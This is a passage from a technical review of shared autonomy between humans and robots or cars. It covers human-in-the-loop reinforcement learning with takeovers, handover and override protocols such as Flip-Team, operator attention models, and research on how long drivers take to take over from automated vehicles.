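*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which learns from takeovers by reinforcement learning rather than by copying the operator. The operator can take over at any step with a 3D mouse, make a correction and return control. The only positive reward comes at the end of the task, when a trained classifier detects success from camera images.

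The system keeps two stores of data. The first starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The second records every step taken during training, and the human's corrections are also added to the first. Each training batch takes half its data from each store, so human data make up more than half of what the robot learns from, even when the operator controls only 5% of the steps. The robot can still do better than the human, because the algorithm uses the data to estimate values and doesn't require the policy to match the corrections.

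The tasks included fitting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling a shelf and using two arms to thread a timing belt over pulleys. HIL-SERL trained for 1 to 2.5 hours on nearly all tasks and six hours on the timing belt, then succeeded in every evaluation trial, usually 100 per task. Policies that copied human data, mostly trained with HG-DAgger on a similar number of corrections, had an average success rate of 49.7%. They averaged 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL.

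Luo and colleagues also removed the corrections and increased the demonstrations to 200. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on a car dashboard task that needed two arms. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a fast movement that is hard to correct midway. Takeovers seem to matter most in long, precise tasks where the robot would otherwise rarely reach the later stages.

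In the training curves Luo and colleagues show, the share of steps under human control eventually fell to zero, but with HG-DAgger it didn't fall consistently. Part of the fall may reflect the procedure, since operators were meant to step in less as the robot improved. The final success rates are stronger evidence because they come from tests of the trained policy.

### Credit for a success after a rescue

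Recording the right action solves only part of the credit problem. Temporal-difference learning passes the value of each state back to the one before it, so when the human takes over and succeeds, the mistakes that led to the takeover also gain value. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, especially early in training, because these corrections inflate the value estimates and can make training unstable.

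Suppose a robot that misaligns a plug would fail 80% of the time on its own, and each failure carries a penalty of 10. The expected penalty of a misalignment is then 8. If the operator rescues the robot every time and rescues carry no penalty, the learner will estimate that expected penalty as 0.

How wrong this estimate is depends on how the policy will be used. If the operator will still be there, the true cost of the misalignment is the cost of the rescue. In the road example, this is 6, with 2 for four steps of human control and 4 for two handovers. A combined process with control and switching costs would include this automatically, and RLIF's penalty works a little like a switching cost. But if the robot will later work alone, the right figure is 8, which can't be found in recordings of successful rescues.

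Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured this inflation. They compared HIL-SERL's value estimates with the rewards that followed in runs where the robot succeeded after a takeover. On the faulty stretches before takeovers, the average estimates were too high in all five tasks, by 0.019 to 0.114. The recorded rewards include successes that the human secured, so the estimates were probably even further above what the robot could have achieved alone.

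PACT first looks for a stretch before the human takeover in which progress towards the goal reversed. It then compares the estimated values of the robot's action and the human's at the takeover. If the robot's action has the higher value, PACT subtracts the difference from the learning targets for the faulty stretch, with the largest reductions near its end. It also trains the policy to move towards the human's action and away from its own. Average success rose from 58% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the share of training steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. In an insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method and 60% without the value correction.

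*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids assigning credit when it is unclear whether the human or the robot earned it. The method fine-tunes VLAs, large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It splits each run wherever control passed between the human and the robot. If the human took over, only the robot's stretch after the last takeover is labelled a success or failure. Earlier stretches get no such label, and the human's actions serve as examples to copy. This also keeps good corrections from being blamed when the robot later fails.

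On three two-armed tasks with soft objects, success rates rose from 36%, 44% and 12% to a best of 92%, 88% and 38% after several extra rounds of training. With the same amount of training as the competing methods, the rates were 60%, 78% and 22%, still the highest on each task. The competing methods differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the runs.

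The method would also have less to learn from if an operator prevented every failure. About half the failed runs in this study had no human help, which gave the learner examples of what happens when a mistake goes uncorrected. Nobody would deliberately collect such data on a real road under permanent supervision.

Teegavarapu and colleagues instead add a reward bonus to the human's steps, so that the robot explores similar actions without having to copy them. With an ordinary critic, a bonus of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95 would raise the value of the state just before the takeover by as much as 0.95, and the robot would learn to get into trouble so that the human steps in. They therefore use two critics. One estimates task rewards alone and supplies the future values, while the other adds the bonus for the current step and guides the policy. As a result, the bonus never raises the value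 of the steps before the takeover, and its influence fades as takeovers become rarer. In simulation and on real robots, success rates were 10–50% higher than with competing methods.

Human data can also correct values that are too high. In an example from *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot wipes writing off a board. A critic trained without human data overrated states in which the writing was only partly erased. A critic also trained on videos of human experience, including recoveries, gave these states lower values.

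### How far the need for help has fallen

Several other studies report that operators step in much less as training proceeds. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), the human's share of the steps fell from roughly 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. The operator didn't know which method was training, so the operator's expectations are less likely to have affected the result. *Recova* (2026) describes a robot learning to draw a mahjong tile. Humans took over in seven of eight runs in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. In a later session with four robot stations running at once, human control took up 11% of the stations' combined time.

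HIL-SERL has become a standard baseline, but its results vary widely between laboratories. One of the lowest sets comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, a different group from the one that developed HIL-SERL. The table gives average success rates, with the range across tasks in brackets:

| Study | HIL-SERL | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues (original) | 100% (100% on every task) | – |
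| Lin and colleagues | 83.7% (75–90%) | 89.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 58.0% (10–85%) | 82.5% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | 5.0% (0–16.7%) | 96.3% |

The tasks, robots and operators differed, so readers can't use the table to rank the new methods. Shorter training may explain some of the low scores, but not all of them, because HIL-SERL reached only 10% on an assembly task after more than two hours in the study by Liu and colleagues. The reported gains over HIL-SERL therefore depend heavily on how well it worked in each laboratory.

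ReF-HIL reached 90% success within 18 to 63 minutes of training. It learns which actions are close to the human's and lets the policy choose freely among them, but pulls it back if it strays further. On a cable-routing task, Luo, Wang and colleagues tested a penalty for every departure from a policy learned from human data. After about 70 minutes, the robot succeeded 45% of the time with the penalty and 90% without it, in one training run each. Imitation can apparently help a robot early in training but limit its performance later.

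UniIntervene++ also trains the policy and the arbitration rule together, but on a real robot. The rule gives control to either the learning policy or one of two automatic helpers. One helper steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration, and the other runs a task-specific program of movements. The rule learns the value of each choice during training, with a penalty for calling a helper. A human can still override everything.

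A rule like this could come to depend on the helpers and fail to detect that the policy had improved. Lin and colleagues therefore make the policy act without the helpers for short periods and measure its progress along the demonstrated path. They lengthen these periods after several good results and shorten them after a safety problem.

The human intervention rate averaged 0.77% over five tasks, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL and 14.29% for the earlier automated method with the lowest rate. This rate excludes the helpers' work. Someone has to provide the demonstrations and the task program in advance, so some of the operator's effort has moved from supervising the robot to preparing for its training.

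## Overrides, requests and agreed handovers

The methods described so far mostly assume that control switches as soon as the arbitration rule μ selects a new controller. In practice, a driver can ignore a request to take over, or grab the wheel without one. A system therefore also needs a handover protocol, which specifies who may start a handover and who must agree to it.

### Who may start a handover

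*A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) sorts systems by whether the human, the machine or both can change the level of autonomy. The last type is called mixed initiative. It also matters whether the other party can refuse, which gives four basic protocols:

| Protocol | Who starts a handover | Who must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central arbiter | the rule μ | nobody | may give control to someone who isn't ready |
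| Machine that asks | the machine | the human | gets no help if the human doesn't answer |
| Human override | the human | nobody | depends on the human noticing trouble |
| Consent | either party | the other party | lets one party block an urgent handover |

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested letting the operator and the software each take control without the other's consent. The software compared the robot's movement towards its goal with what a route planner would have achieved, and switched controllers if the shortfall was large. This worked well in a simulated arena. Operators reported a lower workload when the software could start handovers, whether or not they could too, than when only they could.

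The results were less clear with a real robot searching offices for victims and hazard signs. Twelve people took an average of 366 seconds with a joystick alone, 328 when only they could switch and 350 when the software could switch too. Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant. Handovers rose from 9.1 per run to 15.1 when the software could also switch. The software started 3.4 of these, so the operators must have switched more often, probably to take back control.

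Chiou and colleagues call this a conflict for control. When an operator made a detour, for example to read a hazard sign up close, the software treated it as poor driving because it had only the original goal. The software took over, and the operator took control back. Blocking the software from starting another switch for a couple of seconds after each one did not prevent the conflict. A switching cost might not prevent it either, because the operator and the software were pursuing different goals.

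*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) adds to similar software an estimate of where the operator is heading and whether they are looking at the screen. One rule leaves the operator in charge while they seem to be exploring, and another keeps the machine in charge while they are looking away. Under the new rules, 13 people in a simulated disaster site had fewer conflicts, and average collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23 per run. Completion times were about the same.

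Requiring consent is a more direct solution. Panagopoulos and colleagues describe a scheme by Owan and colleagues in which one party proposes a change of control and the other must accept it before it happens. They also describe a scheme in which the human and the machine negotiate, both making concessions over time. *Negotiating Control* (2024) proposes a negotiation module for a similar purpose. Negotiation may suit a slow inspection robot, but it takes too long when a car is about to crash.

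### A machine that asks

A machine that asks for help leaves the decision to the human. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to send such requests while exploring. The operator could respond by placing a waypoint, which the robot drove to before resuming its own exploration. The operator therefore chose the robot's destination but not each movement.

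The robot learned from 134 recorded episodes in simulation, expanded with interventions generated by a model of novice and expert operators. It was rewarded for exploring new ground and for requests that led to progress. An unanswered request counted as justified if the robot stayed stuck and as unnecessary if it made progress unaided. The network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a human intervention would help. These predictions address a weakness of confidence thresholds, which do not measure whether the human would do better.

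Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot for three ten-minute sessions each, while also checking photographs of objects it had detected. They could intervene at any time in every session. The sessions differed only in the alerts:

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a useful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |

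The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. It increased the area explored by about 5% compared with no alerts, while requests with learned timing increased it by 19%. Most of the participants were novices, and experienced operators might gain less from alerts.

### How Flip-Team transfers control

Flip-Team, the model by Banik and Hovakimyan, combines consent with a human override. At each step, the human and the machine each decide whether to signal for a change of control. The result depends on who is in charge:

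| In charge now | Human signals | Machine signals | In charge next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | no | yes or no | human |
| Human | yes | no | human |
| Human | yes | yes | machine |
| Machine | no | yes or no | machine |
| Machine | yes | no | human with probability p, otherwise machine |
| Machine | yes | yes | human |

The machine can get control from the human only by agreement. The human can try to take control from the machine without agreement, but the attempt succeeds only with probability p. A signal from the human costs h and one from the machine costs a, even if control doesn't change.

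Banik and Hovakimyan point out that the model is still an MDP because both parties minimise the same total cost. Unlike in the combined process described earlier, the action is a pair of signals instead of a choice of controller, and the next controller can depend on chance.

Real cars don't always follow this table. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of people who drive semi-autonomous cars, one driver described the car handing back control when the driver wasn't paying attention. This can't happen in Flip-Team, because the machine keeps control until the human signals. Drivers also described accidentally taking control by gripping the wheel in surprise or barely touching the brake. A model could include these accidents by adding a small chance that control passes to the human without a deliberate signal.

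### When an override is worth attempting

Suppose the machine is in charge. Let Δ be the expected future saving from human control, which is the expected cost with the machine in charge from the next step minus the expected cost with the human in charge. Compared with doing nothing, the other two choices have these expected costs:

- override: h − pΔ
- agreed handover: h + a − Δ

The override avoids the machine's switching cost a but yields the saving Δ only with probability p. An agreed handover always yields the saving, but both parties incur a switching cost.

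Overriding is better than doing nothing when Δ is above h/p. This threshold has a simple interpretation: someone who keeps trying until an override succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, at a cost of h each. Overriding is better than an agreed handover when Δ is below a/(1 − p). It is therefore the best choice when

h/p < Δ < a/(1 − p)

This range exists only if p is above h/(h + a). For h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the minimum is 0.6. The table shows the expected costs with these values for two values of p, where a negative number means an improvement on doing nothing:

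| Saving Δ | Agreed handover | Override, p = 0.7 | Override, p = 0.3 | Best if p = 0.7 | Best if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.18 | do nothing | do nothing |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.12 | override | agreed handover |
| 1.0 | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0 | agreed handover | agreed handover |

An agreed handover is best for large savings because a failed override then means losing more.

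Banik and Hovakimyan's printed theorem gives a different answer when p is small. It recommends an agreed handover as soon as Δ exceeds a/(1 − p), which is about 0.29 for p = 0.3. But with Δ = 0.4, an agreed handover is 0.1 worse than doing nothing. The proof compares the agreed handover only with an override, not with doing nothing. When p is below h/(h + a), the direct comparison favours no handover until Δ exceeds h + a, here 0.5. This is the earlier rule for switching costs, with x = h + a.

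The model also leaves out what may be the best reason to have an override, which is that the machine can be confidently wrong. It assumes that both parties know Δ, so the machine always agrees to a worthwhile handover. An override can then save at most a, the machine's switching cost, compared with the better of the other two choices. If the machine is confidently wrong, it won't agree to hand over, and the human has to choose between overriding and doing nothing. The human should then override whenever Δ is above h/p, and the saving is no longer limited to a.

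### A simulated drone

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* tests Flip-Team on a simulated drone that has to descend to a target altitude in 30 steps of a tenth of a second. The simulated human corrects errors quickly but with more control effort, while the machine is slower and gentler. The switching costs are in the ratio used above, so the minimum p for overrides is 0.6. The value of p is 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the rest. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs from random starting points:

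| Rule | Total cost | Handovers | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always autonomous | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Switch on tracking error | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than manual control's and 11% lower than full autonomy's, although the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. The simulation gave Flip-Team the exact values of p and all the costs, and no people took part.

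The rule based on tracking error put the human in charge whenever the drone's error exceeded 1, and did worse than either controller alone. The paper attributes this to unnecessary handovers, but the rule made about half as many handovers as Flip-Team, so their timing probably matters more than their number. The test included only one error threshold, and a better-tuned rule might have done much better.

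Flip-Team's simulated human is described as overriding throughout the early steps, but p is only 0.3 there, so by the formulas an override can't be the best choice. If the simulation did this, a correct version of the rule might have achieved a lower cost.

Banik and Hovakimyan also simulated a car staying in its lane. Flip-Team's worst-case cost was about 19% lower than full autonomy's, but only about 1% lower than manual control's. This result is weak evidence about overrides because p was 0.6, and with the switching costs in that test, overrides require p to be at least 0.67. In a simpler example with a minimum of 0.64, overriding became worthwhile only at p of about 0.68. At p = 0.9, it was the best choice on 32 of 40 steps.

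### Estimating the chance of an override

Using Flip-Team with a real operator requires an estimate of p, but the papers define p differently. In Banik and Hovakimyan's version with the lane-keeping test, p is the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which depends on factors such as interface delays. In the drone paper, it is the human's tendency to override at all. An earlier version, *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), attributes p to a mismatch between the human's and the machine's goals, and suggests that p would be 1 if those goals matched perfectly. It also offers an alternative that sets p to 1 and gives each party its own costs.

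The difference matters because each meaning needs different data. The drone paper proposes counting, over repeated runs, the occasions at a given step when the machine was in charge and had not asked for a handover. The estimate of p is the share of those occasions on which the human overrode:

p̂ = overrides / opportunities to override

Suppose a driver overrides on 2 of 100 such occasions, and both attempts succeed. The estimate is 0.02, although the chance that an attempt succeeds may be close to 1. If there were only two problems, the driver may also have noticed both. The proposed decision rule would still classify this driver as unlikely to intervene, which could lead to an alert.

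The designer should estimate the success rate by dividing successful overrides by attempts. When estimating how reliably the human steps in, the designer should count only occasions when an override was worthwhile, and identifying these requires an estimate of Δ.

For changes within a run, the paper suggests a running average that gives the latest step a weight of 1 − λ:

new p̂ = λ · old p̂ + (1 − λ) · (1 if the human overrode, otherwise 0)

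With λ = 0.9, an estimate of 0.6 falls to 0.35 after five steps without an override. At ten steps a second, a driver with no reason to intervene would look inattentive after half a second. A larger λ only delays this problem. The drone simulation takes p as known, so it doesn't test either estimator.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the reasons for an override. In their model, the human compares their own intended action with what they expect the machine to do. Written in terms of costs, the probability of an override is

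P(override | s) = Σ_a π_H(a | s) · Φ( q̂(s) − q(s, a) − c )

Here q(s, a) is the expected cost of the human's intended action, q̂(s) is the expected cost of what the human thinks the machine will do, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 0.5, 1 becomes 0.84 and −1 becomes 0.16.

In the earlier lorry example, staying in lane has an expected cost of 3 and changing lane has a cost of 1. Suppose the driver would change lane and c is 1. If the driver expects the car to stay in lane, the chance of an override is Φ(3 − 1 − 1) = 0.84. If the driver expects it to change lane, the chance is Φ(1 − 1 − 1) = 0.16. It remains 0.16 even if the car is actually about to stay in lane, because the driver can't see the car's choice in advance.

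The model also uses steps without an override, which suggest that the human was satisfied with what they expected the machine to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık use both kinds of step to train the machine's policy and estimate the human's expectations. In four simulated tasks, their method did at least as well as every competing method. But the simulated humans used the same model to decide when to intervene, which gave the method an advantage.

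The formula assumes that people usually choose actions with low expected costs, but in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues described earlier, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. So even if we can estimate well when people will override, we can't conclude that the override will help.

### Proposing an action without taking control

A machine can also suggest an action or ask permission to carry it out. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) adds these choices to the MDP. The machine can execute an action, advise the human to take it, request authorisation for it, or do nothing. The human can execute an action, consider a proposal, ask for advice, or do nothing. The state includes the current level of autonomy and the human's attention, which partly determine the outcome of each pair of machine and human choices.

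The human carries out any advice they accept, while the machine carries out any action the human authorises. If the human refuses either, they choose an action instead, so a refused request for authorisation works as a handover.

Shekhar and colleagues illustrate the value of advice with a choice of three bridges, using rewards, so higher numbers are better. The human gives little weight to the future and would choose the first bridge, worth 16.6. The robot looks further ahead and would choose the third, worth about 120. The second bridge has a large later reward, but crossing it costs the robot 40 and the human only 15. If the robot advises the human to cross it and the human accepts, the result is worth about 132. With an acceptance probability of ρ, the advice is worth

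132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ)

This is more than the robot can achieve alone if ρ is at least about 0.90. The gain comes from combining the robot's foresight with the human's lower penalty for crossing, which neither handing over control nor keeping it would do.

The calculation discounts the future differently depending on whether the human accepts. Using the robot's discount factor throughout changes the required acceptance rate only slightly, to 0.89. Reaching that rate would be difficult because the second bridge is worth 14.7 under the human's discount factor, less than the first. The advice would have to change how the human weighs the future.

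In a simulated grid with similar bridges, the robot did better by giving advice than by staying silent at all four positions tested and at every level of the simulated human's attention. At one position, the best advice changed when the human was less attentive, and the robot did better by suggesting a move left than by recommending the bridge below. A machine that plans its advice must therefore account for how the human is likely to respond.

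Asking for authorisation is worthwhile only if the human refuses mostly bad proposals. On the busy road from earlier, the machine is careless 60% of the time, and a careless action costs 10. Suppose the human refuses 90% of its careless proposals and 10% of its careful ones, and drives after each refusal. Leaving out switching costs, the cost per step is:

- careless actions that the human approves: 0.06 × 10 = 0.6
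- human driving after a refusal, including the control cost: 0.58 × 2.5 = 1.45

The total is 2.05, compared with 2.5 if the human drives throughout, so authorisation is better if checking each proposal adds less than 0.45. If the human catches only 80% of the careless proposals, the total is 2.5 before checking is counted. On the clear road, where the machine is never careless, asking permission would only waste the human's time.

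*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using methods from shared autonomy to decide when a software agent should act, ask for information, seek authorisation or return control. Models for these decisions would need to account for whether an action can be undone and whether the human is available. They would also have to keep the agent within limits set by the user, even if the agent predicts better results with more autonomy.

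### Completing a handover

In Flip-Team, a successful handover takes effect by the next step, but a software agent may be halfway through a task when the user steps in. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interrupting an agent, which pauses or stops it, from taking over its work. In both cases, the designer must decide whether the agent stops at once or finishes the current step, and whether the user can undo what it has just done. An agent that stops halfway through moving files, for example, could leave them harder to sort out than if it had finished.

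The new controller also needs to know what is happening. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends telling the new controller the current state, the hazard, the task, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond. It also recommends recording whether the new controller took control, because otherwise each party may expect the other to act.

A modeller can represent an agreed handover by adding a "handover pending" condition to the state, which ends when the new controller confirms. The protocol must specify who acts in the meantime. Leaving the old controller in charge avoids a gap in control, but if the machine requested the handover because it was failing, it has to keep driving until the human responds.

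## The operator's attention, delay and workload

How soon a human can take over depends on what they were doing beforehand. Someone watching the road may need a second, while someone reading may need much longer. The arbitration rules described so far mostly ignore this difference, or reduce it to a single number such as the override probability p. A designer can instead include the operator's attention in the state, so that the rule can take it into account ahead of time.

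### Attention as part of the state

Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, build their model from three MDPs:

- the task under the human operator, with transition probabilities p_H(s′ | s, a);
- the task under the autonomous controller, with transition probabilities p_M(s′ | s, a);
- the operator's attention, which moves from level u to level u′ with probability p(u′ | u, e) after a request e, such as "pay more attention".

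The first two have the same states, but an action can be more likely to succeed under one controller than the other. The third also has a cost of effort for each step. The operator can take over only at certain levels of attention.

The product of the three is a single MDP whose state is the pair (s, u). At each step the plan chooses a controller d, an action a and a request e, and the probabilities multiply:

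p(s′, u′ | s, u, d, a, e) = p_d(s′ | s, a) · p(u′ | u, e)

In one example, a robot arm has to put a small object and a large one into a box. Each attempt by the robot succeeds 85% of the time with the small object and 50% with the large one. An operator with a remote control succeeds 95% and 75% of the time, respectively. The operator is either fully attentive or not attentive at all, and can take over only when attentive. A request for attention works 85% of the time, so the probability that the robot boxes the small object while the operator becomes attentive is 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72.

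The fastest plan starts this way. The robot tries the small object and requests the operator's attention in the same step. An attentive operator then handles the large object, where human control adds 25 percentage points instead of 10. Waiting for the operator wastes little time because the robot does useful work in the meantime.

The plan also chooses which object the operator picks up, so the operator contributes skill but no judgement. In Balazadeh and colleagues' combined process, by contrast, π_H determines what the human does. Fu and Topcu also assume that skill doesn't depend on attention, so a bored operator who is able to take over performs as well as a fresh one. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest a separate operator model for each level of attention, which their solution method could handle with little change.

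### Success against effort

Fu and Topcu want the task to succeed early and the operator's effort to stay low. In the robot-arm example, a failed attempt can be repeated, so the robot would eventually finish without help. Alone, it needs 3.2 attempts on average, compared with 2.4 for an operator who is attentive throughout, so the benefit of the operator's effort is that the task finishes sooner.

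A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. The results of all such plans form the Pareto front. The clear-or-busy road from earlier gives a simple one. Take x = 2, count the human's share of the steps as effort, and leave out the control cost:

| | Human's share of steps | Driving and handovers, cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 0% | 3 |
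| Human drives when busy | 50% | 1.2 |
| Manual control | 100% | 1.5 |

Manual control isn't on the front because trading control takes half the human time and has a lower cost. The front is the straight line between the first two rows. A designer can reach any point on it by using one of those two rules on some journeys and the other on the rest. Along this line, each additional percentage point of human time lowers the cost by 0.036 per step.

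To pick a point on the line, Fu and Topcu first find the best achievable value for each aim alone. They measure how far a plan falls short of each value, scale each shortfall by the range of that aim, multiply it by the designer's weight and minimise the larger of the two results. With a weight of 0.8 on cost and 0.2 on effort, the human would drive 40% of the steps on the road above, at a cost of 1.56 per step. Minimising a weighted sum of the two aims would generally return one end of the line, which is why no control cost could produce a 30% share of human driving in the earlier calculation.

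With the same weights, the plan for the robot arm differs from the fastest one only when the small object remains. An attentive operator still tries to pick it up, while the robot tells them they can relax. If the attempt fails and the operator has turned away, the robot completes the task. The comparison shows the designer where the operator's attention is worth least, which here is on the small object, since the robot handles it almost as well as the operator does.

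The method also covers tasks that never end. The designer writes the requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "visit A, then B" or "keep returning to C". The algorithm finds the sets of states in which the robot can keep meeting the requirements forever, then adds the least effort needed to stay in each set to the effort needed to reach it. Fu and Topcu tested this on a simulated robot crossing a five-by-five grid. On pavement, the operator and the software were equally likely to reach the intended cell. On sand, the operator succeeded 80% of the time and the software 65%. No people took part in either example, and the attention model was given in advance, whereas the designer would have to estimate it for a real operator.

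### Acting late on an incomplete picture

An operator who has just taken over may still respond late. If each command takes effect n steps after the human decides on it, the present state alone no longer determines what happens next, because the last n commands have not yet taken effect. The modeller has to add them to the state. With three possible actions and ten pending commands, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible command sequences for every state of the road.

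The human may also misjudge where the other cars are. A partially observable MDP represents this by giving the decision-maker a noisy observation in place of the true state. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, combine both ideas in a simulated driver that learns by reinforcement learning under three limits:

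- Its estimates of the distance to other vehicles contain random errors, which grow with distance up to a cap of at most 5 metres.
- Its steering and pedal commands take effect up to two seconds late.
- It has an exaggerated aversion to anything that approaches quickly.

The strength of each limit can change from moment to moment. To follow a real driver, the system keeps 20 candidate settings, simulates the last half-second under each, and gives more weight to those that reproduce what the driver did. It then uses the weighted average to predict the next three seconds.

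Sun and colleagues tested the model on 41 people (average age 23) in a full-size driving simulator. Each completed 32 takeovers on a motorway where roadworks blocked the lane, with 4 to 10 seconds of warning. Before the warning, they watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book. From the reported figures, about 349 of the 1,312 takeovers (27%) involved a collision.

The researchers sampled 200 of these collisions and checked how early each method predicted them:

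| Warning before the collision | Adaptive model | Learned driver without the limits | Constant speed and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 s | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| At least 1 s | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| At least 2 s | 58.5% | 0% | 15.0% |

The sample contained only collisions, so the test can't measure how often the model raises false alarms, and a system that warned constantly would have scored 100%. The comparison also lacks a version with the same three limits held fixed, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the limits and how much from adapting them to each driver.

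Eye-tracking gives some support for the inferred limits. On average, more than 75% of the periods in which the model inferred unusually noisy perception overlapped with unusual eye movements. The figure was about 66% for the aversion to approaching objects. But any overlap counted as a match, and at least 35% of the recording counted as unusual under the criteria for noisy perception, so chance alone would produce many matches, though Sun and colleagues don't report how many.

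In one recorded case, the driver responded quickly, braking about a second after the warning. The car then hit a vehicle coming up from behind in the next lane, 9.4 seconds after the driver took over. The model predicted this collision 2.6 seconds in advance.

### How long takeovers take

Most research on vehicle takeovers measures the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, commonly defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average time was 1.14 seconds, with manufacturers' means ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. In 520 cases from published studies, the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The distributions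 have a long tail of slow responses, so a warning timed for the average driver leaves many others with too little time.

Some cars give far less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road tests of two vehicles that asked the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. A driver who waits for such a request will usually react too late, so safety depends on the driver noticing the problem before the request.

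*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found no consistent effect of age, but people took over sooner when they weren't holding a device, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the situation was urgent. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covered 51 studies, instead found that urgent requests were associated with 36.7% longer takeover times. The two may define urgency differently, but designers can't rely on an urgent alert to speed people up.

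Faster takeovers aren't necessarily better. In the meta-analysis of 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2025), an experiment with 15 people, takeover time did not correlate with the number of collisions, while understanding of the situation partially did. A driver may respond by touching the wheel before knowing what is in the next lane.

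Liang and colleagues describe an inverted-U relationship between warning time and results. Results improve once the warning exceeds the time the driver needs, then get worse if it is much too long. For example, drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a small buffer.

### Does the human's policy stay the same?

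Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that people don't change their policy because control has switched. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, recorded 15 drivers during emergency takeovers and found that their steering changed clearly over the first few seconds. Drivers hardly steered during the first second, steered too far and corrected themselves from about 2 to 6 seconds, and became steady after about 6 seconds. These times are approximate because the researchers identified them largely from three drivers' recordings.

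The assumption is therefore wrong for the first seconds after a handover, though it may be reasonable for a driver who stays in control for several minutes. It does the most harm when turns are short or the takeover is urgent. The triage scenario partly models this by having a distracted human overlook cars for one step after a switch, but real drivers seem to need longer than a moment to recover.

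Adding the time since the takeover to the state, as suggested earlier, would multiply the number of rows in the table by about 60 if the modeller tracked each step of the first six seconds at ten steps a second. Using only three stages (no control, overcorrection and steady driving) would triple it. For the driving simulation of Balazadeh and colleagues, the human's policy would need about 5,600 rows with three stages, compared with more than 110,000 if each step were tracked.

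Even three stages may not be enough, because recovery differs between people and occasions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, skilled drivers understood their surroundings sooner than novices did. *Highly automated driving* (2025) identifies working memory as the main personal ability that determined whether drivers avoided a collision.

A slow recovery can reverse the best decision. On the busy road, the machine costs 6 per step and the human 2.5. Suppose that for the first three steps after taking over, the human is careless 80% of the time instead of 20%, which raises the cost to 8.5. The human takes over when the road becomes busy and hands back when it clears, with x = 2. The table gives the saving per busy spell compared with leaving the machine in charge:

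| | Busy spells average 10 steps | Busy spells average 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Human ready at once | 31.0 | 3.0 |
| Human needs three steps to recover | 14.7 | −7.5 |

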